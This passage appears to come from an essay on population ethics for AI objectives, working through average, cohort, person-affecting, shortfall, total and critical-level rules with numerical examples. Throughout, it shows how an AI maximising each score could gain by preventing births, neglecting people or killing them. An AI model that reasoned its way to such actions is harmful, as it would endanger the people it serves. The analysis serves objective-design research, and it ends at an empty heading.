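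Under the removal test, preventing these births would make G negative, because existing people would lose the benefit. But if the average life contains 80 units, and a simulated person would get 20 and bring everyone else a total of 10, preventing the birth still raises the average. Earlier in the exchange, Chappell conceded that it is "a bit of a bullet to bite" to say that adding happy people can make things worse, but he thought the alternatives were worse. Nick means his case to be harder to accept, because the new person would also benefit existing people. Chappell is not an average utilitarian, but he gives average welfare some weight alongside other things.

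### Ancient Egyptians and other background lives

Under A1, whether a new life is below the average depends on how well all other lives went, including those of people who died thousands of years ago. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised this as an objection in 1981. Derek Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984, when he wrote that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". If archaeologists found that the ancient Egyptians had been much happier than anyone thought, our estimate of the average would rise, and some births that had seemed to improve the world would turn out to make it worse.

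An AI that maximised A1 would therefore need an estimate of how well past lives went, and its designers would have to decide whose lives to include. Tarsney and Thomas's rough estimates are that about 100 billion people have ever lived, and fewer than 10 billion are alive today. Including other mammals would add at least 660,000 trillion lives since the dinosaurs died out, and including all vertebrates would raise that figure several hundred times. Most of these animals were small and died young, so Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly below it.

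Including animals in the average would reverse the recommendation in Hurka's case. If the average covers only humans, a life at 90,000 is 10,000 below it and the AI should prevent it. If the average also covers a few hundred thousand trillion animals at about zero, the same life is nearly 90,000 above it and the AI should aim for as many like it as possible. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the number of unaffected lives grows, A1 comes to rank options like a rule that adds up how far each new life is above or below a fixed level, the average of the unaffected lives. So whether the AI has an incentive to prevent births or to encourage them, and how strong that incentive is, might depend on a decision about whether to count animals such as mice.

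The AI's confidence that all these lives existed also matters. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a hypothesis on which only 1,000 people ever live. Adding one unit to somebody's life raises the average by a thousandth if that hypothesis is true, and by a hundred-billionth if 100 billion people live. Even after multiplying by the probabilities, the unlikely hypothesis contributes about 100 times as much to the expected score. Tarsney (2023), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, applies this reasoning to the hypothesis that only one person exists, and argues that this possibility can outweigh everything else in the calculation. He leaves open whether this refutes average utilitarianism, shows that it needs its own theory of how to decide under risk, or is an unexpected argument for egoism.

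An average that counts only the future rewards killing people who have little time left. Tarsney and Thomas describe a different problem, which arises when two agents act at different times and each averages only over the people in its own future.

The first agent must create either one person at 0, whose life will end before the second agent acts, or one person at −1, who will live later. The second agent will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

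- If the first person's life is already over, the second agent ignores it and creates the one person at 6, since 6 is a higher average than 5.
- If the person at −1 is there, the second agent has to include them. The three people at 5 now give an average of 3.5 and the one at 6 only 2.5, so it creates the three.

The first agent averages over everyone in both cases, and gets 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. It therefore creates the person whose life is worse than nothing, only to change what the second agent will do. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the first agent and 5 for the second. An AI that recalculated its average at every step could end up in the same conflict with itself.

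### Comparing people only with others born in the same year

Grill's sum of averages is meant to keep what is attractive about A1 without making an AI's choices depend on how well the Egyptians lived. It averages the lives that start in each year and then adds up those averages. The Egyptians' lives affect only the averages for the years in which they were born, which an AI can't change now.

The rule also avoids Hurka's extinction case. Each further year of births at 90,000 adds 90,000 to the sum, and a year without births adds nothing, so the score is much higher if humanity continues. Grill thinks this is right because he values humanity lasting a long time.

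The rule discourages births of people whose lives would fall below the average for their birth year. If 100 people are born in a year with lives at 90, one more at 50 lowers that year's average to about 89.6. If the same person were born in a year with no other births, they would add 50. Tarsney and colleagues note that the rule treats an extra life as neutral only if it is exactly average for its year. They think this fits badly with the intuition Grill appeals to, that one more unexceptional life makes no difference.

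Grill proposes smoothing the averages so that the exact date of a birth matters less. Each year's figure would cover all births within 15 years on either side, so a year would count as empty only if it were in the middle of at least 31 years without births. One birth every 31 years would then be enough to keep any year from counting as empty. If an AI could make each of these people as satisfied as anyone could be, no larger population would score higher.

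Grill considers a similar case, in which a single happy person, perhaps with artificial companions that don't count as persons, clones herself on her deathbed. He suggests that much of what seems missing from such a world is culture and diversity, which the measure of well-being was never meant to capture. For anyone who still objects, he suggests giving separate credit for the number of births, up to a limit such as a million in each period.

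Tarsney and colleagues reply that the problem of the Egyptians recurs when the Egyptians are contemporaries. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica, deciding whether to have a child, would have to consider how well people were doing in Egypt, which she had no way of knowing. If other species count, a couple might do well to avoid conceiving in a year when cicadas hatch, because their happy child would make more difference to the average of a smaller group. People born in the same year in galaxies too distant to contact would matter too. Being born in the same year doesn't seem enough to make one life relevant to the value of another.

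Tarsney and colleagues consider one case decisive, in which delaying one person's birth raises the score from 37 to 45 although all three people are worse off. A1 would rank the outcomes correctly, because it divides by three in both and everyone has lost a unit. An AI with some influence over when people have children could move births between years to improve the averages, even if this made everyone worse off. One might object that a child born years later would be a different child. Tarsney and colleagues answer that the result is hardly more acceptable then, since the rule still favors the outcome that is worse for everyone else.

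The cohort rule also gives some people more weight than others. One unit of satisfaction raises the average for a year by 1 divided by the number of births in that year, so an AI gains more by helping people born in years with few births. This can make killing rewarding again. If an AI kills one of 100 people born in the same year, and the victim loses 40 units, that year's average falls by 0.4. If the freed resources give 5 units to one of ten people born in another year, that year's average rises by 0.5. The score goes up, although neither the total nor A1 would reward the killing.

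Grill sees the problem with the weights and restricts his rule to future people whose lives are worth living. He wants to value existing people some other way, because it seems implausible that helping someone should be worth half as much if the population turns out to be twice as large. With that restriction, the rule would no longer endorse the killing in this example, but it would still discourage creating any good life that was below average for its year.

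### One terrible life or nine fairly good ones

Sometimes an AI can't prevent births and can only influence which ones happen. Suppose nine people's lives each score 1.0, on a scale where negative values mean a life worse than no life. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 0.8, while adding nine people at 0.5 lowers it to 0.75. An AI that maximises the average would therefore create the one person whose life is worse than no life rather than the nine whose lives are fairly good.

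Arrhenius (2000) named this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. A rule implies it if adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare, when neither addition affects anyone else. In the example, creating nobody gives the highest average, 1.0, so averaging doesn't reward misery as such. But every added life below the average lowers it, and enough small reductions add up to more than a large one. With six people at 0.5, the two options tie at 0.8. With seven, adding the person at −1 instead gives the higher average.

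A scale from 0 to 1 has no negative values, so the Sadistic Conclusion can't be stated on it, but averaging can still favor adding one person who is worse off over adding several who are better off. Starting from the same nine people, adding one at 0, whose preferences are all frustrated, gives an average of 0.9, while adding three at 0.5 gives 0.875.

Tarsney and Thomas show that for any number of people with terrible lives, adding them all can be better on A1 than adding some larger number of people with good lives. In a huge population with an average of 1.0, for example, adding 1,000 people at −1 lowers the average less than adding 4,100 at 0.5.

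Grill's rule has the same consequence within a year. Tarsney and colleagues describe a year in which ten people are born with lives at 10. Adding one birth at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two births at 1 instead lowers it to 8.5.

If most lives are bad, maximising the average can favour creating a miserable person over creating nobody. Parfit imagines a hell run by sadistic tyrants, where almost everyone has a life much worse than nothing. The tyrants truthfully promise that any children born there will suffer slightly less than their parents. If ten people each have a welfare of −0.9, adding a child at −0.8 raises the average to about −0.89, so the average principle favours having the child.

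Rules that mix averages with totals don't easily avoid this problem. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed one that multiplies the average by a function of population size that grows more slowly as people are added, so it behaves like the total in small populations and like the average in large ones. Arrhenius tests it on a world with one person at welfare 100, setting the rule so that each additional person adds 0.9 times as much to the function as the one before. Adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the rule ranks adding the bad life above adding the two good ones. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves more generally that any rule meeting a fairly mild condition implies the Sadistic Conclusion if it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. The latter is Parfit's name for an implication of using the total, that a large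 enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent ones.

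## Person-affecting rules, and which of them discourage costly or dissatisfied people

An average can go up without anyone being better off, and Narveson (1967) took this as a reason to stop scoring populations at all. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, he imagines the king of a country called Fervia announcing that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does go up, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thinks parents commit the same fallacy if they argue that they ought to have a child because the child would be happy. The people who already exist gain nothing, and the child isn't happier than before, because the child didn't exist before.

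The same reasoning seems to count against removing people, since removing someone of below-average happiness makes nobody happier either. An AI objective that considers only gains and losses to particular people therefore looks like a promising fix, but its designers would have to decide which people to include. Philosophers who share Narveson's starting point have given different answers, and each answer discourages different births.

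In the examples below, nine people are alive, an AI can influence whether a tenth is born, and each score is the total satisfaction of the people included in it. As before, u is the tenth person's satisfaction and G is what the others gain from that person's absence.

### Only the people alive now

In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) complains that writers on this subject often mix several views together, and he separates them into exact rules. Under his "strict presentism", one outcome is better than another if it is better for the welfare of people who exist now, and outcomes that don't differ in that respect are equally good. He suggests that the philosopher David Heyd may hold this view, and that Narveson's early work sounds like it.

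Person-affecting rules are attractive because duties seem to be owed to somebody. Narveson holds that whenever we have a duty, it must be possible to say on whose account we have it. In his view, a choice that affects nobody is not a moral matter, and "How large a population you like is purely a matter of taste".

A presentist score leaves out u, so preventing a birth raises it exactly when G is more than 0. Suppose nine people have 9 units of a resource and each needs 1. A tenth person would also need 1, have a secure claim to it, and be completely satisfied. After the birth, the nine would share 8 units and their combined satisfaction would fall from 9 to 8, while the total over all ten people would still be 9. A presentist AI would therefore gain 1 by preventing the birth, even though the total would be the same either way.

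The original tenth person needs 4 units but gets only the one spare unit, for a satisfaction of 0.25. The other nine are fully satisfied whether or not this person is born, so a presentist AI has no reason to prevent the birth, even if the person's life would be constant agony. Presentism selects against people who would make existing people worse off, regardless of how satisfied the new people would be.

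Many hard-to-satisfy people would be costly, but only if somebody has to provide for them. If the law guarantees the tenth person 2 units, as in the earlier variant, the AI gains 1 by preventing the birth. It would gain just as much by getting the guarantee repealed before the birth.

If a newcomer would be useful to the people already alive, G is negative and the birth raises the score, however bad the newcomer's life is. Arrhenius imagines an energy policy that makes present people slightly better off but leaves waste that will make future people miserable. If the country rejects the policy, different people will exist in the future and have very good lives. Strict presentism favours the policy, no matter how many people it makes miserable.

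Few people would defend a rule that strict, and there are softer versions. The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed giving the living standards of existing people extra weight, for example by counting them double. The AI then gains by preventing a birth when 2G is more than u, whereas under a plain total it gains when G is more than u. The fully satisfied newcomer who leaves the others 1 unit worse off makes no difference to the plain total, but with double weighting the AI gains by preventing the birth.

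In a 1978 paper that Arrhenius quotes, Narveson proposed that nobody ought to add to the population at the expense of those who would otherwise exist, even if total utility would rise, which turns the presentist incentive into a duty. Narveson left most other decisions about having children to the parents, but held that parents who can choose which child to have should have the happier one. This exception selects against children who would be hard to satisfy, which strict presentism does not do.

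### People who will exist whatever the AI does

Presentism also ignores people who haven't been born yet but certainly will be. Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* suggests counting "beings who already exist, or at least will exist independently of that decision". Arrhenius calls this necessitarianism. A necessary person exists in every outcome the AI could choose, and a contingent person exists in only some.

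Anyone whose birth the AI can prevent is contingent by definition, so the condition is again that G is more than 0. But G now also includes gains to future people who will exist in any case. If the tenth person wouldn't make anyone now alive worse off but would use up something that a necessary person will need in 50 years, a necessitarian AI has a reason to prevent the birth and a presentist AI doesn't.

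Who counts as necessary depends on what the AI can do. Arrhenius argues that a person's identity depends on who conceived them and when, and that any major social policy affects when people have children. After several generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without the policy. He suggests that doubters ask whether they would exist if the First World War had never happened. For an AI that helps run a whole society, almost everyone born more than a few generations from now is contingent. The more influence the AI has, the closer its necessitarian score comes to a presentist one.

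Another rule compares outcomes in pairs and counts only the people who exist in both. Arrhenius shows that this rule can rank outcomes in a cycle. Suppose outcome A has Xavier at welfare 2 and Yasmin at 1, outcome B has Yasmin at 2 and Zoe at 1, and outcome C has Zoe at 2 and Xavier at 1. B is better than A for Yasmin, C is better than B for Zoe, and A is better than C for Xavier. No score can rank the three outcomes this way, so the rule doesn't give an AI a quantity to maximise.

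### People who will actually exist

Actualists count everyone who has existed, exists or will exist, and nobody else. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, attributes the view to Quine, Mary Warren, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, and several more recent philosophers. They reason that merely possible people have no interests that anyone could harm. Bax, in *What is Moral Actualism*, describes a woman, Kalani, who leaves for New York and so never has the baby she might have had. It seems odd to say she should have considered that baby's interests.

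Under this rule, whether the tenth person counts depends on what the AI does. Let u be 0.8 and G be 0.5. If the AI allows the birth, the tenth person is actual, and their 0.8 outweighs the 0.5 that the others lose. If it prevents the birth, the tenth person never counts, and the others are 0.5 better off. Each choice is correct under the rule once the AI has made it, so an actualist AI could settle into either policy.

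Under actualism, the AI can be wrong whether or not it creates a tenth person whose life would be worse than nothing. Suppose this person would be at −5 but would make the others better off by 1 in total. If the AI creates them, their −5 counts and outweighs the others' gain, so it should have refrained. If it refrains, only the others count, and they have missed out on 1. Arrhenius objects that the right choice shouldn't depend on which choice the AI makes. Hare rejects actualism partly for this reason in *Voices from another world* (2007).

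Hare also discusses a "weak" version, which judges each option by the people who would exist if the AI chose it. Bax defends a view of this kind. With u at 0.8 and G at 0.5, both allowing the birth and preventing it pass, the first judged by all ten people and the second by the nine. That may be acceptable as a rule about what is allowed, but it doesn't give the AI a single quantity to maximise.

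Gustafsson's newer objection concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose an AI can create Alice alone at welfare level 2, or wait. If it waits, it can then create either Alice at 1 and Bob at 7, or Alice alone at 3.

At the second step the AI would create both, since Bob would then be actual and 8 is more than 3. It can foresee that waiting would leave Alice at 1. If it doesn't wait, Bob will never exist, so only Alice counts, and the AI creates her immediately at 2. It has given up a unit of Alice's satisfaction to stop itself from creating Bob, who would have had the best life available to anyone. Gustafsson shows that the same happens if the actualist averages satisfaction instead of adding it.

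### A complaint needs somebody to make it

Neither presentism nor necessitarianism gives an AI a reason to prevent the creation of someone whose life would be agony, if that life would make nobody else worse off. Most people think there is a strong reason to prevent such a life, but that nobody has to have a child just because the child would be happy. Jeff McMahan named this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry in 1981.

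Narveson had already tried to explain the asymmetry. He reads the utilitarian principle as "if a person exists, he should be as happy as possible". You can comply with a duty of this form by making the person happy or by having no such person, and you break it only if someone exists whom you have failed. A childless couple hasn't failed a child, though the parents of a miserable child may have. Narveson adds that a duty to keep promises isn't a duty to make as many promises as possible. Johann Frick, who defended the asymmetry in a 2014 dissertation, similarly argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on those people existing.

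It is a good argument, but it means that an AI that minimises complaints can always avoid a person's complaint by preventing their birth, since someone who never exists can't have one. How many births this discourages depends on how badly off someone has to be to have a complaint.

The least demanding standard is a life worth living. The score then ignores a new person's satisfaction unless it is negative. For a life worth living, an AI gains by preventing the birth only if G is more than 0, as under presentism. For a life at −5, the AI gains by preventing the birth even if the others would lose up to 5. The tenth person, at 0.25, has no complaint if 0 is the point below which life is worse than nothing. A scale from "not at all satisfied" to "fully satisfied" doesn't include such a point, so the designers have to choose one. If they put it at 0.3, the tenth person has a complaint of 0.05.

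Even this mild standard discourages ordinary births once there is some risk of a bad life. Suppose one new life in a thousand will be at −5 and the rest at 8. Each birth then adds an expected complaint of 0.005, and the score gives no credit for the happy lives. The philosopher Nils Holtug raises this as an objection. If the last people on Earth could have billions of happy descendants and a few miserable ones, and would be equally happy themselves either way, the asymmetry implies that they should let humanity end.

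### When the AI could have done better

Narveson's wording, "as happy as possible", suggests a more demanding standard, which Meacham (2012) makes precise in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. A person's peak is their highest lifelong well-being in any available outcome, where an outcome in which they don't exist counts as 0. An outcome harms each person who exists in it by the difference between their peak and their well-being in that outcome. The right option is the one with the least total harm. Meacham hopes this view captures the asymmetry while avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and several other standard problems.

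Here is the rule applied to the tenth person, with 10 units to share out:

| Option | Harm to the tenth person | Harm to the other nine | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth, tenth person gets 1 unit | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Birth, tenth person gets 4 units | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No birth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI could satisfy the tenth person fully, but only by taking 3 units from the others. So somebody has a complaint whatever the AI does after the birth. If the tenth person needed only 1 unit, like everyone else, the birth would involve no harm, and the AI would have no reason to prevent it. In this example the rule discourages the birth because the person is hard to satisfy, even though giving them the spare unit takes nothing from the others.

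This rule does not discourage creating people whom nothing could satisfy. If the tenth person would be at 0.25 however many units they had, 0.25 is their peak and they have no complaint. But if an AI discovers an expensive treatment that would bring them to 1.0 and decides not to provide it, they have a complaint of 0.75. A more capable AI has more ways of satisfying people, so it may have more reasons to prevent their births.

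In an online discussion of the paper, Meacham gives a case in which nobody is especially hard to satisfy. An AI can create three people at welfare levels 1, 2 and 3, the same three at 2 each, or nobody. The person at 1 in the first outcome is 1 below their peak, as is the person who drops from 3 to 2 in the second. Only creating nobody avoids harm, so the rule requires it. Meacham says he has no firm stance on which view is right.

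The other half of Meacham's title concerns different people who might occupy the same place. Derek Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who could have a child now, whose life would be hard, or wait and have a different child, whose life would be better. Meacham pairs the two children across the outcomes and measures the first child's harm against the second child's level of wellbeing. Without this pairing, the first child would have no complaint. Hare similarly suggests that what sometimes matters is what would have happened to the person who would have been in your position.

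This is a sensible answer to Parfit's case, but it also removes the exemption for people whom nothing could satisfy. If an AI can create someone stuck at 0.25 or someone else at 1.0, the first person now has a complaint of 0.75, even though they could not have been better off.

### Every unmet preference counts against a life

The most demanding standard is complete satisfaction. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) defends antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all, other things being equal. In his best-known example, we paint a tree in Sydney red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. She now has a satisfied preference, but it is hard to see what good we have done her.

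Fehige expresses this with sentences of the form "if this person wants something at this time, then it is so". Such a sentence is false only when the person has the want and it isn't met. It is true if the want is met or the person doesn't exist, and Fehige treats these two cases as equally good, so a preference can count against an outcome but never in its favour.

In the 1993 edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer compared preferences to entries in a ledger. On this view, creating a preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit, so satisfying a new person's preferences wouldn't make up for killing somebody else.

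A shortfall rule turns these ideas into a score. Each person adds a shortfall of 1 − u, with u on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI minimises the sum. The tenth person, at 0.25, adds 0.75 and the other nine add nothing, so preventing the tenth person's birth brings the sum to zero. In general, preventing a birth lowers the sum when u < 1 + G. The condition for the average was u < m + G, and m is never more than 1, so the shortfall rule discourages every birth that the average discourages. It also discourages some births that raise the average, such as that of a person at 0.95 in a population that averages 0.8, who adds a shortfall of 0.05.

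If the births wouldn't make anyone else worse off, the AI gains most by preventing those of the people who would be hardest to satisfy, then the next hardest, and so on. The incentive continues until nobody would have an unmet preference, which for human beings probably means until nobody is left. With an average, it stops once everyone is equally satisfied. Minimising the average shortfall instead doesn't solve the problem, because that is the same as maximising average satisfaction.

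The next table shows how much an AI gains by preventing the tenth person's birth under each rule, in three versions of the example. Negative numbers are losses.

| Rule | Needs 4 units, gets the spare 1 | Needs and gets 1 unit that the others need | Needs 4 units, law guarantees 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism, necessitarianism, or the asymmetry with 0 as the standard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Actualism, if the AI allows the birth | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
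| Actualism, if the AI prevents it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meacham's harm | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shortfall | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

Meacham's rule and the shortfall rule give the same numbers here because the AI could fully satisfy everyone in at least one outcome. If the tenth person were stuck at 0.25, the shortfall would still be 0.75, but the harm under Meacham's rule would be 0 unless the rule paired the tenth person with someone better off.

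Fehige's own principle compares two populations by matching people up, counting anyone who doesn't exist as completely satisfied, rather than by adding up shortfalls. It ranks creating the tenth person as worse than not creating them if the others are unaffected. But if the others would miss that person even slightly, the principle may not rank the two options. Arrhenius points out that it can't even rank a population of tormented people against a population with one more person, where every life is blissful but includes some frustration. An AI needs a more complete ranking, and adding up the shortfalls is the obvious way to get one.

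### Why most of these rules protect the living

Person-affecting rules protect people who are already alive much better than people whose births an AI might prevent. Living people have existed whatever the AI does now, so presentists, necessitarians and actualists all count them. Meacham's measure of harm also covers them, because it compares whole lives and a murder victim's life is shorter than it could have been. If the AI kills someone who would have gained d from their remaining years, and the others gain G, the score improves only when G is more than d.

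This is the same condition as for the total and the whole-life average. Like those objectives, these rules count the victim's loss in full but don't forbid killing, so an AI can still gain by killing the tenth person at 40 if that person has a claim to 2 units every year.

A designer could also lose this protection by accident if the score updates "now" at each step. Suppose an AI adds up rewards over time, and the reward at each step is the total satisfaction of the people alive at that step. Newborns count as soon as they arrive, so the sum is the total over everyone alive from now on, and the score isn't presentist. If the reward is instead the average satisfaction of the people alive at each step, the sum is Hurka's A2, which rewards killing.

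To get a presentist score, the designer has to fix the list of people who count before the AI compares its options. If the designer fixes it only once, when the AI starts running, people born later never count. Hibbard's fixed list raises this issue. Killing someone born later would improve the score whenever the people on the list gained from it, however happy the victim was. As people on the list died, the AI would serve fewer and fewer people at everyone else's expense.

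Making a new list of the people who count at each decision protects everyone who is alive at the time. It also changes the AI's objective whenever someone is born, because that person starts to count. An AI that foresaw this could act before the birth, for example by signing away resources the person would later have a claim to.

Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whatever the AI does. If a designer takes "exist" to mean, say, being alive in ten years, and the AI is able to kill any person, the rule counts nobody. It protects people only if "exist" means existing at some time, so that a person killed today still counts.

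### When preferences end at death

Shortfall rules are the main exception. Suppose the tenth person is 40 and would live for another 40 years at 0.25. If they live, they add a shortfall of 0.75 a year, or 30 in total. If their preferences lapse when they die, killing them reduces that total to zero. Their wish to go on living lapses too, so it doesn't protect them.

Killing someone at 0.95 with the same number of years left would reduce the shortfall by 2. Other people's grief adds to the shortfall, but an AI that killed everyone at once would leave no preferences unmet and get the best possible score from then on.

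If preferences survive death, the result depends on which ones do and for how long they count:

- **All of them, for every year the person would have lived.** A dead person is then at 0, and 40 years of that make a shortfall of 40. This is 10 worse than letting the tenth person live, and 10 is exactly what they lose by dying.
- **Only the wish to be alive.** If this makes up half of what the person cares about, death adds 0.5 a year, or 20 in total. Killing the tenth person still saves 10. Killing someone at 0.8 would cost 12, because that person's shortfall over 40 years of life would be only 8.
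- **All of them, but counted once, at the moment of death.** The shortfall from dying is at most 1, against 30 from living.

Under the second of these versions, if nobody else is affected, the AI gains by killing anyone who would be below 0.5 and loses by killing anyone above it, so the people who are worst off have the least protection.

Fehige's own formulation falls somewhere in between. It specifies when each want is held, so if a man wants on Monday to be alive in ten years and an AI kills him on Tuesday, Monday's want is frustrated. Wants he would have formed on Wednesday don't count. This gives some protection to people with plans, but hardly any to a newborn, who has no wants about the distant future. Singer's use of the ledger also assumes that death leaves some debits uncancelled, since otherwise a replacement would have nothing to make up for.

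### What the defenders say

Fehige accepts that "Nothing can be better than an empty world" because he thinks the only alternative is an obligation to have children, which he finds harder to believe. Arrhenius replies that one can think a world full of very satisfied people better than an empty one without obliging anyone to create it, because parents' autonomy matters too. That seems right about people, but it helps less with an AI that maximises a score. Such an AI will try to bring about whatever the score ranks highest, and the score won't include autonomy unless somebody adds it.

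A defender of shortfalls can also reply that existing people have preferences about the future. Many want children, and many want humanity to continue. If the tenth person's parents would each be 0.5 less satisfied without the child, preventing the birth adds 1 to their shortfall and avoids only 0.75. This protects wanted children, and it makes an AI's treatment of unborn people depend on how much others want them. The protection fails if the AI can remove everyone who has such wishes and their preferences stop counting when they die.

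*Actualism, asymmetry and extinction*, a LessWrong post, suggests a different reply, which is to judge outcomes by what people's preferences favour instead of counting how many are frustrated. In its example, a woman called Alice has a preference about Bobby, a boy whose parents may die. Bobby's death might seem as good as his parents' survival if we looked only at whether the preference was met, but the preference would never lead Alice herself to see his death as an improvement. A designer who took the post's advice would have to ask people what they think of the removals, which a satisfaction score doesn't normally measure.

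Narveson has since given up utilitarianism, but in a later article he still denies that parents benefit a happy child by having it. He thinks that, by and large, people should have as many children as they want and can handle. That gives parents a permission, which a score can't express. When Narveson would leave the choice to the parents, having the child gets the same score as not having it, so the smallest loss to somebody else decides between them.

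All these replies accept that a good life gives no reason to create the person who would live it. The philosopher Timothy Sprigge objected to Narveson that if a miserable child has a reason to complain, a happy child has a reason to be grateful. Parfit (2017) notes that if an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for somebody, it would not be worse if there were no people. McMahan has since taken a middle position in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*. He argues that causing someone to exist can be good for that person but not better for them than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse.

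If the AI's score counts this good at full value, preventing a birth raises the score only when G is more than u. But Arrhenius shows that a person-affecting rule that adds up these benefits ranks outcomes exactly as the total does, so it also implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

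## Total, critical-level and worst-off rules under the same test

An objective of maximizing total welfare gives an AI no reason to remove a person who is hard to satisfy if the AI decides everyone's share, because it can give that person nothing instead. This holds as long as a person with nothing has welfare of zero or above.

Neglect can be just as deadly. If the AI controls food or medicine, a person who gets none will die. The AI gains nothing from the death itself, but it won't use resources to prevent it if they would add more to other people's satisfaction.

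With 9 units for the ten people, the AI could bring everyone to about 0.69. Instead, it leaves the tenth person at 0 and brings the others to 1.0, because that makes the total 9 rather than 6.9. Sen objects that when only the sum matters, even the smallest gain in the sum outweighs the most blatant inequality. He also reports the best-known defence, from the philosopher Richard Hare and the economist John Harsanyi, who argue that giving equal weight to equal interests just means adding up utilities. A unit does four times as much for any of the nine as for the tenth, so an AI that gave it to the tenth would be treating that person's satisfaction as worth more than four times anyone else's.

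### When the total does reward removal

If a neglected person would be below zero, removing them gives a higher total than neglecting them. Suppose the tenth person has a painful illness that puts them at −0.5 without treatment, and each unit of treatment raises them by 0.375. With 10 units, the AI satisfies the other nine and has 1 unit left, which brings the tenth person to −0.125. The total is 8.875, and preventing their birth would raise it to 9. With 11 units, the tenth person reaches 0.25 and the total is 9.25, so preventing their birth would lower it to 9. Whether the total rule rewards this removal therefore depends on how many units the AI has.

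The AI can also be rewarded for removing a person who uses resources it can't withhold. In the earlier variant, the law guaranteed the tenth person 2 units, and removing them raised the total from 8.5 to 9. Removal raises the total only when the guarantee exceeds 1⅓ units. At 1.2 units, the tenth person is at 0.3 and the others are short by only 0.2 combined, so removal would lower the total.

If the AI can change the law, it has an even stronger incentive to get the guarantee repealed than to remove the tenth person. After repeal, it could give that person 1 unit and reach 9.25, compared with 9 if it removes them.

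### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total also rewards adding people, and most of its critics object that this leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. For example, slightly more than a trillion people with welfare of 0.01 each have a higher total than ten billion people with welfare of 1.0 each.

Under the total rule, an AI filling a world with people would also have to consider how much each person needs. Four units of resources could fully satisfy one person like the tenth or four people like the others. The AI gets no reward for preventing the tenth person's birth if that birth leaves nobody else worse off, but it is rewarded for spending the resources on people who are easier to satisfy. Over many generations, that could leave few hard-to-satisfy people even if the AI never removed anyone.

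Philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion include John Mackie, Richard Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, according to Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). Tännsjö argues, roughly, that the lives in the larger population are worse, but there are so many more of them that together they are worth more. In 2021, a large group of philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, Ng and Greaves, agreed that a theory of population ethics can be satisfactory even if it implies the conclusion.

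### Subtracting a critical level

Critical-level rules avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount for each person. *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) defines the simplest version, which subtracts the critical level from each person's lifetime utility and adds up the results. A new life at the critical level leaves the score unchanged if it affects nobody else, and a life below it lowers the score.

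If c is the critical level, preventing a birth raises the score when u < c + G. This is the condition for the total when c is 0, and for the shortfall rule when c is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition for the average has the same form, with the current average in place of c.

Suppose the critical level c is 0.5. In the original example, the nine satisfied people contribute 0.5 each and the tenth, at 0.25, contributes −0.25, for a score of 4.25. Without the tenth person, the score is 4.5. Neglecting the tenth person would lower the score further, because a person at 0 contributes −0.5. Until the AI has a second spare unit to bring the tenth person up to the critical level, it scores higher by preventing the birth.

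Killing the tenth person is different. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, the critical level is 2 and two people have lifetime utilities of 4 and 1.

| What happens to the second person | Score |
|---|---|
| Lives a full life, at 1 | (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1 |
| Dies early, at 0 | (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0 |
| Is never born | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The best outcome is the one in which the second person is never born. But once they exist, an early death makes the outcome worse unless the others gain more than the victim loses. The victim still counts, as in a whole-life average, so the critical level is still subtracted for them after they are killed.

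This protection depends on counting whole lives. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.5 from each living person's satisfaction every year. A person whose satisfaction is 0.25 then lowers the score by 0.25 a year, and killing them 40 years early raises it by 10. The designer can avoid this by adding up everyone's satisfaction each year and subtracting the critical level for each person only once, when that person is born. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, worked out critical-level rules for histories in which people's birth dates and lifespans differ.

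### How many people each rule would choose

*Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) studies a planner who divides a fixed resource equally and decides how many people there will be. It shows that the best population under the average rule is always one person. Under the total rule, the best population grows with the resource, and under critical-level rules it shrinks as the critical level rises.

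For example, suppose there are 144 units, everyone is identical, and a person who gets x units has a lifetime welfare of √x − 1. One unit is then just enough for a neutral life.

| Rule | People | Units each | Welfare each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 36 | 4 | 1 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Critical level of 1 | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| Average | 1 | 144 | 11 |

With twice the resources, the first three populations would double and the last would still be one person. Everyone in this example is equally hard to satisfy. The total rule rewards preventing births beyond the 36th only because each further person would reduce the others' combined welfare by more than their own life would add.

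### The case for a critical level, and its price

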